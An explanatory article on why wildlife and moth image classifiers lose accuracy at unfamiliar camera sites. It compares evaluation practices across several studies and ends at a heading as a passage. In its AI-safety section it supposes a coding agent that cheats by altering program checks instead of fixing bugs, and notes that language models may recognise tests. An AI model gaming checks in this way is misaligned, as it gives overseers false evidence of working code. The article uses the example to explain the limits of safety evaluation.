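# Why Wildlife and Insect Classifiers Fail at New Sites, and What This Teaches AI Evaluation

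## Classifiers, sites and the question of transfer

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Ecologists use classifiers to name the animals in photographs from unattended cameras, because the cameras produce far more pictures than people can look through. Such a classifier often makes very few mistakes on new pictures from the places where its training pictures were taken, but many more on pictures from other places. Researchers have reported this pattern for nearly a decade, according to *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026), a paper on a model that detects British mammals. People who test AI systems for harmful behaviour face the same kind of problem, because they observe a system in one set of situations and have to judge what it will do in another.

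### What the cameras produce

A camera trap is a fixed camera that photographs animals automatically, either when motion or heat triggers it or on a timer. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes the usual routine. A passing animal triggers a burst of images, about one per second. Biologists return once a month to change the batteries and memory card, and experts then sort the images by hand. Wind and warm air rising from the ground also trigger the camera. At some places, up to 70% of the photographs contain no animal (Beery, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021, *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset*). The place where a camera stands is called a site, or a "location" in many papers. Because the camera does not move, every picture from one site shows much the same trees, rocks and slope.

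*Automated monitoring of insects system* (Lord, Teagle and colleagues, 2026) gives the plans for an insect camera trap with nearly 200 units in the field, in more than 30 countries. An ultraviolet lamp attracts moths to a white board, and a camera photographs the board every 60 seconds from sunset until an hour before sunrise, so a moth that sits there for an hour appears in about sixty pictures. One drive holds about 340,000 pictures, enough for a season from May to September. Other devices film insects passing through a net trap, and software then cuts still images out of the frames.

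The main reason to label images automatically is to save time. The ecologist Daniel Thornton estimates in Washington State University's *AI Cuts Wildlife Tracking Time from Months to Days* (2026) that sorting the pictures from one project takes six or seven months, and sometimes a year, even with a team of student assistants. A classifier does the same work in days. For insects, expertise is scarce as well as time. Scientists have named about 160,000 species of moth, and thousands of them may occur at a single place. Roy, Alison and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a standardized framework for AI-assisted, image-based monitoring of nocturnal insects* that few people can identify them.

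Some labels also trigger an action without a person checking them first, so a mistake is more serious than a wrong entry in a spreadsheet. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, mentions predator traps in New Zealand that arm themselves only when their software recognises a target species, and suggests a feeder that would open for grey squirrels, an invasive species in Britain, and stay shut for the protected red ones.

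### What a classifier takes in and gives out

A computer stores a colour photograph as a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue. A classifier takes in these numbers and outputs a probability for every category on its list. Its answer is the category with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. It calculates the probabilities with a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, a program runs labelled pictures through the network and gradually adjusts the weights so that the right label gets a higher probability. The network can learn to use any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the right label, whether it is on the animal or in the bushes behind it.

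SpeciesNet, a widely used classifier from Google, has 2,498 categories. *Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports that it was trained on more than 65 million images. A second model, MegaDetector, draws a box around each animal in a picture, and SpeciesNet then labels whatever is in the box. Many current systems have these two stages.

A classifier's list of categories limits what it can get right. DeepFaune, a French classifier for European wildlife, has a single category for squirrels, so it cannot distinguish red squirrels from grey ones, even in a sharp photograph.

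### Training, validation and test images

Developers divide their labelled pictures into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the classifier's weights, and the validation set to make choices such as when to stop training or which of several versions to keep. They use the test set for neither purpose, and publish the classifier's score on it. That score estimates only how well the classifier will do on further pictures that arise in the same way as the test pictures did.

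Choosing a test set at random is sensible when the photographs are unrelated, but not when they come from fixed cameras. A study by Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, allows a rough calculation of how serious the problem is. Their 47,279 images came from 36 sites in Canadian parks, where each trigger produced five shots one second apart. For one of their two experiments, they put a random 90% of the images into the training set and the other 10% into the test set. If a test image came from a complete burst, each of the other four shots had a 90% chance of being in the training set. The chance that none of them was there is about 0.1 to the fourth power, or one in 10,000. Practically every test image therefore had a near-copy in the training set, taken within four seconds of it.

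The obvious fix is to keep all the images in a burst on the same side of the split. Mahfoud, Chiavassa and colleagues (2026) went further in *Deep learning-based hierarchical insect classification using camera trap imagery*. They kept together all images of one insect group from the same device on the same day, because one insect often set off several recordings. Their data also show that many images can come from very few animals. The 3,060 images of one family of flies, the Bibionidae, came from four videos of a single fly over ten minutes, and the test images for that family came from one video of one fly.

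Keeping bursts together doesn't remove the second kind of near-copy, the repeated background. Fergus sorted 48,364 images into 27,357 groups, using file names and two measures of visual similarity, and kept each group on one side of the split. Even so, 16–18% of the validation and test images had the same camera framing as some training image, with a different animal photographed at a different time in front of the same scenery. A developer has to hold out the whole site to remove this overlap.

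Beery and colleagues built their 2018 experiment around this difference. They chose 20 sites in the American Southwest at random and set ten aside, nine for testing and one for validation. At the other ten, pictures from odd-numbered days went into a test set, and pictures from even-numbered days supplied the training set and a little validation data. The result is two tests of one classifier:

- A **familiar-site test** uses new images from sites that also supplied training images. The paper's word for it is "cis".
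- A **new-site test** uses images from sites that supplied none. The paper's word is "trans".

Both tests are legitimate, but they measure different things. A park that leaves its cameras in place for years mostly needs the familiar-site figure, though the vegetation and animals change even at a fixed camera. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) examine this problem at 546 camera traps in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*. A project that downloads somebody else's classifier needs the new-site figure. Readers can easily mistake the familiar-site figure for the new-site one, because most published accuracies come from conditions close to the training data, as Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues (2026) observe in *SatoyamaCT*, a study of crop-damaging wildlife in Japan.

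### Accuracy, precision, recall and macro F1

Accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly, and error is the rest. A seemingly small fall in accuracy, from 96% to 92%, doubles the error from 4% to 8%.

Accuracy can mislead when some species are common and others rare, as they are at nearly every site. The table below uses invented counts for a classifier that labelled 1,000 images of three species. Each row shows how it labelled the images of one species.

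| True species | Images | Answer "deer" | Answer "fox" | Answer "marten" | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deer | 940 | 935 | 5 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Fox | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Marten | 20 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The classifier is right 957 times (935 + 20 + 2), an accuracy of 95.7%, but it misses half the foxes and nine out of ten martens.

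Recall measures such misses: of all the images that really contain a fox, it is the share that the classifier calls "fox", here 20 of 40. Precision measures false alarms: of all the images that the classifier calls "fox", it is the share that really contain one, here 20 of 25. The F1 score combines the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

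and stays low if either of them is low. The marten row has perfect precision and still scores 0.18. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores over species, so that a rare species counts as much as a common one. Here it is 0.59. A program that answered "deer" every time, without looking, would reach 94% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.32.

Real results follow the same pattern. The insect classifier of Mahfoud and colleagues is more than 98% accurate at the coarsest level, separating insects from arachnids, but it recognises only about one arachnid image in six. In *The iWildCam 2019 Challenge Dataset*, Beery, Morris and Perona (2019) chose macro F1 to score a public competition because they wanted entrants to work on the rare species.

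Macro F1 has its own weakness, because a few images can change it a lot. In the main evaluation set that Fergus used, which had 20,212 images and 14 species, the red squirrel appeared in only three images, all from one sequence, so a fourteenth of the final score depended on a single encounter.

### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it processes in use. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (2026) notes that camera-trap images have become a standard example of it in machine learning. A new site can differ in vegetation, lighting, camera model and season. For moth classifiers, there is often a shift even at the first site, because developers train them on photographs from museums and hobbyists. These photographs differ from trap images in pose, lighting and image quality, according to *Bridging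 Domain Gaps for Fine-Grained Moth Classification Through Expert-Informed Adaptation* (2025).

Some notation helps to separate two things that can change. Write *x* for an image and *y* for the species in it. The chance of meeting a given pair is

$$P(x, y) = P(y) \times P(x \mid y),$$

where the first factor is how common the species is and the second is what its pictures look like. New scenery changes the second factor. A species-mix shift, which machine-learning papers call "label shift", changes only the first.

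The second kind can lower accuracy a lot by itself. If the invented classifier is moved to a site with 200 images of deer, 300 of foxes and 500 of martens, and pictures of each species look just as they did before, its recall for each species stays the same. It now labels about 199 deer, 150 foxes and 50 martens correctly, so its accuracy drops from 95.7% to about 40%.

### The same question in AI safety

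A safety evaluation is a test, run before or after release, of whether an AI model does something harmful or unwanted. Deployment is the model's real use after release. The evaluation measures behaviour in situations its designers thought of and could build, but the decision to release concerns the situations users will bring.

The developer of a coding agent, an AI system that edits and runs software on its own, might want to know how often the agent cheats by altering the checks on a program instead of fixing the program. Evaluators write 200 small artificial software projects, each with a bug and a tempting shortcut, and the agent takes the shortcut in two of them, a rate of 1% for projects of that sort. Customers then use the agent on fifteen-year-old code that spans thousands of files and contains half-finished changes by people who have left the company. The 1% doesn't show how often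 the agent will cheat there. The rate could be lower if real projects seldom offer such an easy shortcut, or higher if long and frustrating tasks make the agent more likely to take one.

Adding more repositories of the same kind would narrow the uncertainty about the 1% but would not help answer the question about customers, just as more pictures from the same ten cameras provide little information about an eleventh. If the evaluators wrote all 200 from four templates, they may have closer to four independent observations than 200, for the same reason that a burst of five photographs of one deer counts as one observation. The main limit of the comparison is that a language model, unlike a moth classifier, can sometimes recognise that it is being tested.

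Ecology is a useful comparison because an expert can usually check a label by looking at the photograph, and because researchers can count sites and hold some out. Researchers have also measured the failure many times, with different animals and cameras and on several continents.

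## How much accuracy camera-trap classifiers lose at new sites

In 2018, Beery and colleagues reviewed earlier work on classifying camera-trap pictures and found no results for sites outside the training set, although one team had reached 94.9% accuracy on a collection of three million pictures from the Serengeti. Their own experiment at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) was the first controlled measurement of the accuracy lost at new sites. Later studies in Canada, the United States and Borneo also found losses, ranging from about 5 to 60 percentage points.

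### The Caltech experiment

Beery and colleagues deliberately kept all 20 cameras in one region, the American Southwest. The plants and animals were much the same from one camera to the next, so a new site differed from a familiar one mainly in its scenery, lighting and camera. This is therefore a milder test than moving a classifier to another continent.

The 57,868 pictures were either empty or fell into 15 animal categories, some of them single species (such as coyote) and others groups (such as birds). The training set had 13,553 pictures, the familiar-site test 15,827 and the new-site test 23,275. The team split pictures by odd and even days because vegetation and species change with the seasons, and splitting at a single date had made even the familiar cameras' pictures look different in the test.

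The researchers took Inception-v3, a standard network already trained to label everyday photographs, and trained it further on the camera-trap pictures. In each run they saved two versions, one they expected to do best at familiar sites and one they expected to do best at new sites. The familiar-site errors below come from the first version and the new-site errors from the second.

| What the classifier labelled | Error at familiar sites | Error at new sites | Rise in points | New error ÷ familiar error |
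|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole picture | 19.06% | 41.04% | 22.0 | 2.15 |
| Cropped animal | 8.14% | 19.56% | 11.4 | 2.40 |
| Whole picture, best of burst | 17.70% | 34.53% | 16.8 | 1.95 |
| Cropped animal, best of burst | 7.06% | 15.77% | 8.7 | 2.23 |

For the cropped rows, the classifier received only the part of each picture inside a box that human annotators had drawn around the animal. For the burst rows, it labelled every picture in a burst, and the most confident label counted for the whole burst. None of these rows includes empty pictures. Including them hardly changed the whole-picture result (20.83% against 41.08%), so recognising empty scenes wasn't the main difficulty.

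Cropping removed 57% of the errors at familiar sites and 52% of the errors at new ones. Because it removed about half the errors at both, the gap between their error rates narrowed from 22.0 percentage points to 11.4. But errors fell by a slightly larger proportion at familiar sites, so the ratio of the new-site error rate to the familiar-site error rate rose.

The increase in percentage points is more useful to someone who has to correct the labels by hand. In 1,000 pictures, moving to new sites adds about 220 mistakes for the whole-picture classifier and about 114 for the one that works on crops. The ratio shows how much a published error rate from familiar sites understates the error at new ones. A project that chose the crop classifier, the better of the two, and planned for 8.14% error would get 2.4 times as many mistakes as it expected.

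### More pictures from the same cameras

A shortage of pictures from the ten training cameras does not fully explain the loss of accuracy at new sites. Beery and colleagues trained on a quarter, half and all of the pictures from each training site. In these runs, accuracy on cropped animals at new sites was 80.6%, 83.0% and 83.4%, so the last doubling of the data added 0.4 points.

They also plotted the error for each species against the number of training pictures of that species, and fitted lines through the points. On these lines, 500 training pictures gave an error of 5.33% on cropped images of animals at familiar sites, but matching that error at new sites took 10,000. "Error" here means one minus the area under the precision-recall curve, not the share of wrong labels. The points scatter widely around the lines, with an average r² of 0.261, so the number of pictures accounts for only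 about a quarter of the variation between species. The result supports the claim that matching the error at new sites takes many times more training pictures, but the factor of twenty is too rough to use for planning a labelling budget.

Performance at new sites stayed surprisingly flat when the team increased the number of training sites from two to ten. They expected the gap to narrow with far more than ten, and later studies with more varied training data do show an improvement.

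### Finding an animal and naming it

The Caltech team also trained detectors, programs that draw a box around an animal. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the human-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. The detectors were scored by mean average precision, which summarises precision and recall over all confidence thresholds and is 100 for a perfect detector. One detector fell from 77.1 at familiar sites to 70.2 at new ones, and another from 77.6 to 71.4. Their shortfall from 100 grew by about 30%, compared with 115% for naming animals in whole pictures. When the detectors could use the best picture in each burst, the difference almost vanished, with one scoring 84.8 at familiar sites and 84.1 at new ones, and the other 86.2 and 85.4.

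These detectors kept most of their performance at new sites, but that performance was only moderate. At a threshold low enough to catch 95% of the animals, only about one predicted box in a hundred was correct.

Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, found the same contrast in a very different dataset. They trained two networks on about three million pictures from 18 studies in ten American states. The first network detected whether a picture contained an animal. It was 97.3% accurate on pictures held back from the training collection, 90.6% in South Africa, 93.9% in New Zealand and 94.1% in Tanzania, although most of the animals in those countries were species missing from its training data. A high score is easier to get with only two possible answers, but the drop of three to seven points was still small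 compared with that of the second network, which had to name the species.

### Larger tests in North America

That second network is the species model of MLWIC2, a free software package for biologists. It distinguishes 58 species or groups of species. On a random tenth of the pictures, held back from training, it was 96.8% accurate. Tabak and colleagues then ran it on four North American collections that had contributed nothing to the training set:

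| Outside collection | Pictures | Accuracy | True species among top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saskatchewan, Canada | 5,200 | 91.3% | 93.8% |
| Caltech Camera Traps, US | 218,147 | 56.2% | 74.4% |
| ENA24, US | 5,285 | 50.7% | 64.9% |
| Missouri, US | 5,008 | 36.3% | 65.2% |

The weights and the home score are the same in every row, so the 96.8% can't be used to predict whether accuracy on the next collection will be 91% or 36%. Location isn't much help either, since the best result came from another country and the worst from the middle of the United States. Even where the network's first choice was unreliable, the right answer was often among its top guesses. The developers suggest that this may be enough for a project that is searching for one rare or invasive species and will check the candidates by hand.

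Schneider and colleagues had far fewer pictures, but their comparison was cleaner because it used one collection and one set of labels. Their 36 cameras in Alberta covered dense forest, riverways, mountain cliffs and open plains, and their 55 categories included human activities such as hiking and hunting. For the new-site test, they divided the cameras into five groups and trained five times, leaving out a different group each time. DenseNet201, the best of six networks, was 95.6% accurate at familiar sites and 68.7% at new ones, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points across the five runs. The other five networks lost between 27 and 29 points. Combining all six networks' votes raised accuracy to 95.9% at familiar sites and 71.2% at new ones.

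By this count, error in the Canadian study grew sevenfold, from 4.4% to 31.3%, while in the Caltech study it roughly doubled. Much of the difference probably comes from how each study split its images for the familiar-site test. The Canadian team's random split left near-copies of the test pictures in the training set, so 95.6% overstates accuracy even at those same cameras. The Caltech study split its images by day, which kept pictures from the same burst on the same side of the split. Tabak and colleagues also split their images at random, so their 96.8% may be too high for the same reason.

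Some of the Canadian loss also came from a lack of training pictures rather than unfamiliar scenery. A few species, such as the Canada goose, appeared only at particular cameras. When those cameras were in the held-out group, the network had few or no training pictures of the species and could hardly have identified it anywhere. This still affects users at a new site, but it is a different problem from failing to recognise a known animal against an unfamiliar background.

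### How far the camera moves

Norman, Bischoff and colleagues (2023), in *Can CNN-based species classification generalise across variation in habitat*, used 378,000 labelled pictures from a research area in Malaysian Borneo, where earlier fieldwork had graded the forest around each camera on a five-step scale of disturbance, from untouched forest to scrub and open ground. This let them test a classifier separately at new cameras in a grade of forest it had been trained on and at new cameras in a grade missing from the training set, two cases that most studies mix together. They scored the classifier by F1 averaged over 14 categories.

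A network trained on one grade of forest scored 0.76 on new pictures from the same cameras, 0.32 at new cameras in the same grade, and 0.27 at new cameras in another grade. Nearly all of the loss came with the change of camera, so a project manager could not have relied on the classifier at new cameras just because they were in the same forest. The team built separate datasets for the two ways of splitting the pictures and chose the categories by slightly different rules, but the drop from 0.76 to 0.32 is probably too large for those differences to explain.

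They then trained on mixtures of two, three and four grades while keeping the total number of training pictures fixed. At new cameras in grades that were missing from training, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.36 with two grades and to 0.41 with three, and the fourth added nothing. Because the number of pictures never changed, the gain must have come from their variety. Tabak and colleagues also found that accuracy on outside pictures climbed as they trained on one, three, six and finally all 18 of their datasets. The amount of data probably grew too, so the Borneo result is better evidence that variety itself helps.

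This doesn't really conflict with the flat result at Caltech. The ten cameras there came from one region and offered little variety, while adding a grade of forest in Borneo meant adding many cameras at once.

Cropping helped much more in Borneo than it had at Caltech. With all five grades in the training set, the score at new cameras was 0.47 for whole pictures and 0.77 for crops. Crops from familiar cameras scored 0.87. The Borneo crops came from an early version of MegaDetector, which sometimes missed animals that were half out of the frame or showed only a leg or a tail. Norman and colleagues left those pictures out of the main comparison, but when they counted each one as a mistake, the crop classifier's accuracy fell by 5%, a small loss compared with the gain from cropping.

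### The iWildCam benchmark

Machine-learning researchers wanted a standard version of this test to compare methods on the same cameras. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets whose test data differ from their training data in realistic ways, includes iWildCam, a set of camera-trap pictures with 182 categories. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), iWildCam has 129,809 training pictures from 243 cameras, a familiar-site test of 8,154 pictures from the same cameras, and a new-site test of 42,791 pictures from 48 others. Some labels are wrong, mostly because annotators marked whole bursts of activity, so a frame can be labeled with an animal that has already left it. These errors probably lower scores on both tests.

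The measure is macro F1, as in the earlier iWildCam competition. The *WILDS* baseline, a network trained in the ordinary way, scored 31.0% at new cameras. The highest score listed in Wizwand's *Multiclass Classification on iWildCam WILDS 2.0 (OOD)*, a web page that compiles published scores, is 46. A method called FLYP reached it in December 2022 by adapting a large pretrained image model. At familiar cameras, FLYP scored 59.9, according to Wizwand's *Wildlife Species Classification on WILDS-iWildCam ID (test)*. Its score was therefore about 14 points lower at new cameras, even though it was trained on images from 243 cameras. FLYP's scores are from 2022 and don't show how well a model from late 2026 would do.

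A classifier with a macro F1 of 46% can have much higher accuracy, because many of the 182 categories are rare. The two measures can also fall by quite different amounts at new sites. In the Canadian results, DenseNet201's accuracy fell by 27 points, while its F1 fell only from 0.794 to 0.698. Across all six networks, F1 fell by 0.04 to 0.14.

The reason seems to lie in the species list. Of the 55 Canadian categories, 41 had fewer than 500 training pictures, and the network's recall on those averaged 0.75 and varied greatly even at the training sites. These categories make up three quarters of the F1 average, which therefore started low and had less room to drop. For accuracy to drop by 27 points, the network must also have got many pictures wrong in the frequent categories, such as elk, white-tailed deer and empty frames. The F1 scores alone would therefore understate the loss for someone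 counting a common species such as deer.

### Why the losses differ so much

The table sets the main results side by side. Beery and colleagues reported errors, which appear here as accuracies.

| Study | Training data from | Tested at | Measure | Familiar sites | New sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beery and colleagues, whole pictures | 10 cameras | 9 cameras, same region | Accuracy | 80.9% | 59.0% |
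| Beery and colleagues, crops | 10 cameras | 9 cameras, same region | Accuracy | 91.9% | 80.4% |
| Schneider and colleagues | About 29 cameras | About 7 cameras, same parks | Accuracy | 95.6% | 68.7% |
| Tabak and colleagues | 18 studies | 4 outside collections | Accuracy | 96.8% | 36.3–91.3% |
| Norman and colleagues, whole pictures | One grade of forest | New cameras, same grade | Average F1 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
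| FLYP on iWildCam | 243 cameras | 48 cameras | Macro F1 | 59.9% | 46% |

The difference between the last two columns is not a valid way to rank these classifiers. The choice of measure alone can change the loss from 27 points to 10, as it did in Canada. The familiar-site column also mixes strict and lenient tests, and a lenient test makes the loss larger even if the classifier performs the same in the field.

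The breadth of the training data explains part of what remains. It clearly mattered in Borneo, where the number of pictures stayed fixed. But MLWIC2 was trained on pictures from 18 studies and still did poorly in Missouri, so broad training data don't guarantee good results at a particular site. A model probably does better when its training data include places with similar scenery, cameras and animals to the new site, which may have been the case in Saskatchewan. Tabak and colleagues suggest that the variety of places and camera positions in the training data explains their better results, but that doesn't explain why the same variety wasn't enough elsewhere.

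The distance between sites is also an ambiguous guide to how much accuracy a classifier loses. It matters less than how much the pictures change and how fine a distinction the classifier has to make. The Borneo classifier lost more than half its score even though all the cameras were in one research area, while the network trained on three million pictures, which only had to detect animals, lost a few points between America and Tanzania.

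### Two tests from late 2026

The studies described so far used networks that are now several generations old. Current two-stage systems start from much larger pretrained models. In October 2026 Fergus tested DeepFaune-UK, a version of the French DeepFaune classifier retrained on 28 British categories. He ran it on 20,212 pictures from MammalWeb, a citizen-science archive, and compared it with the original DeepFaune and with SpeciesNet.

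| Model | Exact species required | Coarser labels accepted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-UK v1.2 | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| DeepFaune v1.5.0 (parent line) | 56.5% | 91.4% |
| SpeciesNet | 59.0% | 73.4% |

In the left-hand column, the British model is far ahead. In the right-hand column, a label counts as correct if it is as specific as DeepFaune's own categories allow, so "squirrel" is correct for a grey squirrel. On this looser rule, the French model is slightly ahead of the one Fergus had retrained. The retraining had mostly made the labels more specific, and the French model recognised British animals about as well without it. SpeciesNet gains 14 points on the looser rule because it gives a broader group when no species is probable enough. It labelled 2,609 pictures "rabbit and hare family" and 2,264 "deer family". Under the looser rule, the first label is correct for a rabbit, but the second is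 too broad for a roe deer.

Some of the test pictures may not have come from new sites. Fergus found that 1,039 of the candidate test pictures were exact copies of pictures in his own archive, most of them in the training set. He removed every burst that contained a copy, but other pictures from the same cameras may have remained, so he repeated the test on 1,850 pictures from the 26 contributors with no copies. On the looser rule, DeepFaune-UK scored 90.5%, the French model 89.9% and SpeciesNet 79.1%, so shared cameras don't seem to have inflated DeepFaune-UK's result. Fergus had also used the MammalWeb pictures earlier to choose a detector, which gives his own system a slight advantage.

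The British test, which used a modern network, reproduced the Caltech finding about the quantity of training data. Under the looser rule, the classifier was 88.7% accurate on MammalWeb when trained on a random tenth of the crops, about 150 per category, and averaged 87.9% when trained on all 42,719. That difference is no larger than the variation between repeated runs. Starting from a newer pretrained model improved accuracy more than training on ten times as much data did, but this advantage disappeared on the 1,850 pictures from unshared contributors.

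Fergus's second test, reported in November 2026 in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, covers African wildlife. DeepFaune-SSA is a similar two-stage system for 33 kinds of animal south of the Sahara, trained on 52,292 pictures. The test set had 31,131 pictures from savanna in Kenya, desert in Namibia and woodland in Malawi, none of them from a collection used in training. DeepFaune-SSA had an accuracy of 0.901 and SpeciesNet 0.530 on the 27,678 pictures that could be given an exact species label. The other 3,453 showed close relatives of animals on DeepFaune-SSA's list and counted only towards a looser score, which was 0.903 for DeepFaune-SSA.

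Misidentification accounts for only a small part of the gap between 0.901 and 0.530. SpeciesNet found an animal in 97.7% of the pictures but named a species in only 57%, and those names were right 93.6% of the time. For another 31.7% it returned a true but broader label, such as "bovidae family" (the family of cattle and antelopes) for a buffalo. The test counted these broader labels as wrong because a ranger who had asked for an alert about buffalo would not get one. That rule is fair for alerts, but a correct "bovidae" still saves work when someone is sorting a season's pictures. About 85% of SpeciesNet's labels were true, although some were no more specific than "animal". Scoring with coarser labels halved SpeciesNet's deficit in the British comparison, but the African comparison doesn't report those scores.

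The tester's own group built the winning model and two of the three losing ones. Others can repeat the comparison because the test pictures, models and scoring code are public, but most of the training pictures are confidential. SpeciesNet ran with its default settings, and its threshold for falling back to a broader label could be lowered, though this would cause more errors. But nobody checked whether SpeciesNet's training set included some of the test pictures, and any overlap would have raised its score.

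The other two losing models are single-stage, meaning they find and name the animal in one pass. Fergus's group trained them on the same regional pictures as DeepFaune-SSA. They found no animal in about a quarter of the test pictures, although every picture contained one. DeepFaune-SSA, which uses MegaDetector to find animals, missed 1.6%. The Caltech result that finding animals transfers better than naming them therefore depends on the detector. MegaDetector was trained on pictures from many projects around the world, and detection learned from one regional collection transferred much less well.

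DeepFaune-SSA's F1 fell by about nine points or about one on outside pictures from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, depending on which score from its own collection is the baseline. The loss is hard to state because no familiar-site test exists for those cameras. The whole system had a macro F1 of 0.902 on the outside pictures, while the classifier alone had 0.991 on held-out crops from its own collection. Those crops already came from cameras with no pictures in the training set, so the gap is closer to the effect of moving to other projects in other places, plus any effect of the detector. On its own held-out pictures, the whole system had an F1 of 0.916, but many boxes around real animals that the annotators had not marked lowered that score.

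Accuracies near 90% at outside sites are a clear advance on the 59% and 69% of the early whole-picture tests, even though the animals, cameras and scoring rules all differ. The models that reached them had a regional species list and a broadly trained detector, and other models at other sites may not do as well. Fergus cites the 546-camera study by Jeon and colleagues, in which large general-purpose biology models did poorly at many sites until they were adapted to local conditions.

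## How insect classifiers do on images from field traps

The mammal classifiers were trained on camera-trap pictures and then run on camera-trap pictures from other places. Labelled pictures from insect traps are scarce, so most insect projects train a classifier on photographs taken by people and then run it on trap images. In the moth studies that tested the same classifier on both kinds of image, accuracy was about 7 to 50 percentage points lower on the trap images. These losses combine the effect of a new site with the effect of a different kind of image.

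### Why insects are harder

A mammal classifier may have to choose among a few dozen species. Jain, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *Insect Identification in the Wild*, trained moth classifiers on 2,497 species for north-eastern North America and 2,603 for western Europe. Many of these species look extremely similar, and few experts can label the images. Cheerkoot-Jalim, Simon-Chane and colleagues (2026), in *A structured literature review of computer vision methods for insect identification*, counted 1,634 species across 111 studies, including repeats, which is at most 0.03% of the estimated 5.5 million insect species.

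The images are also poorer. A moth covers only a small patch of the white board behind it, while a deer can fill much of a camera-trap picture. Many crops from the trap images that Jain and colleagues collected were smaller than 64 by 64 pixels. Insects overlap, blur as they move or sit half outside the frame. Many projects build their traps with cheap webcams or bare camera modules, so sharpness, contrast, lighting and compression differ between projects.

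For these reasons, labels from one project's traps are of limited use to another. Jain, Cunha and colleagues (2024), in *A machine learning pipeline for automated insect monitoring*, say that experts would have to start labelling again whenever the hardware or the region changed, and that rare species would probably still be missing. The team instead used the Global Biodiversity Information Facility (GBIF), a public database that pools records from museums, research institutes and websites where amateurs post sightings. It has millions of labelled moth photographs. But a person with a camera can move closer, wait for the moth to settle and keep the sharpest shot, while a trap photographs whatever lands on the board from a fixed distance.

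When a classifier trained on ordinary photographs is used on trap images, the camera, distance, light, background and pose all change at once. The location may change much less, because Jain and colleagues used GBIF photographs of each species from anywhere on Earth, including the regions where the traps stood. The scenery that causes errors in mammal classifiers also matters less here, because most of these traps photograph insects against a plain pale board. Most of the loss of accuracy probably comes from the change in the kind of image, but the experiments can't separate that effect from the effect of location.

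### The AMI study

Jain and colleagues named their collection AMI, for Automated Monitoring of Insects. The training part comes from about 2.5 million photographs of 5,364 moth species. The team removed duplicates, thumbnails, caterpillars and eggs, and capped the training set at 1,000 photographs per species, though 907 species had fewer than 20. They kept all photographs of the same sighting together when they split the images into training and test sets.

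The trap part of the dataset has 2,893 images from 22 stations in five countries. Eleven stations were in Denmark, four in the United Kingdom, three in Vermont, two in Quebec and two in Panama. Entomologists who knew the local species labelled 52,948 insects. Of these, 37,105 were not moths, and 1,738 were too unclear to tell whether they were moths. The entomologists identified the other 14,105 as narrowly as each image allowed, but could name the species for only 5,374 (38%).

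The team trained five kinds of network on photographs alone and tested them on both photographs and trap images. The table shows three of the five. To make the comparison fairer, the team calculated the photograph scores using only species that also appeared in the region's trap images.

| Region | Network | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on trap images |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-eastern America | ResNet50 | 89.39% | 71.86% |
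| North-eastern America | ConvNeXt-B | 91.66% | 76.75% |
| North-eastern America | ViT-B/16 | 87.94% | 77.43% |
| Western Europe | ResNet50 | 90.25% | 79.39% |
| Western Europe | ConvNeXt-B | 92.48% | 82.87% |
| Western Europe | ViT-B/16 | 89.22% | 82.44% |

ResNet50, an older standard network, made 2.7 times as many errors on American trap images as on photographs. With the same training recipe, the score dropped 17.5 points from photographs to trap images in America and 10.9 points in Europe, so a project can't estimate its trap score by subtracting another region's drop from its own photograph score. The network with the better photograph score can also do worse on trap images. In America, ViT-B/16 scored 1.5 points below ResNet50 on photographs but 5.6 points above it on trap images.

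Some of the loss may come from species-mix shift. Both tests covered the same species, but a moth that is common at a light trap may not be common in people's photographs.

A user would probably get lower accuracy than the last column shows. The species scores cover only moths that an expert could identify from the image, and those images are likely to be clearer than the rest. The team also left out 16 species that appeared at the traps but had no training photographs. In real use, a classifier would misidentify every moth of those species.

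The species classifier also depends on an earlier step that separates moths from other insects. A network trained for that step was 97.8% accurate on photographs and 86.5% on trap images. It found 95% of the moths, but only 68% of the crops it labelled "moth" contained one. At these rates, it would pass about 6,200 flies, beetles and other insects to the species classifier along with 13,400 moths. Most of the mistakes were on very small insects. On crops with a side longer than 150 pixels, precision rose from 68% to 90%.

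The size of the trap test matters too. In their pipeline paper, Jain and colleagues had reported 95.1% for the moth step on 1,000 crops from trap images, and 77.8% for naming species on a small set of trap images from Quebec and Vermont. On the larger collection, the figures were 86.5% and 71.9%. The models and species lists weren't identical, but a project that relied on the small tests would have been too optimistic about both steps.

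### Panama

The networks were least accurate in Central America. Experts could rarely identify the species of a moth from Panama, so Jain and colleagues scored the networks by genus, a group of closely related species. Identifying the genus is normally easier, yet accuracy ranged from 41% to 56%, compared with 75% to 86% in the other two regions.

Jain and colleagues attribute this to the training set, which had about 99,000 photographs for Central America and more than a million for each of the other regions. But a shortage of photographs can't be the whole explanation, because ConvNeXt-B was 88.6% accurate on new photographs of all 636 Central American species, nearly matching its accuracy in America and Europe. Its results on photographs did not predict its results on trap images.

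The Panama figure is also the study's least certain. It comes from two cameras on three nights, and the experts identified only 12 genera. When each genus counted equally, accuracy rose to between 59% and 71%, so the networks must have done badly on one or more of the common genera. A few more nights, with different moths flying, could have changed the overall figure a lot.

### Mixed-resolution training

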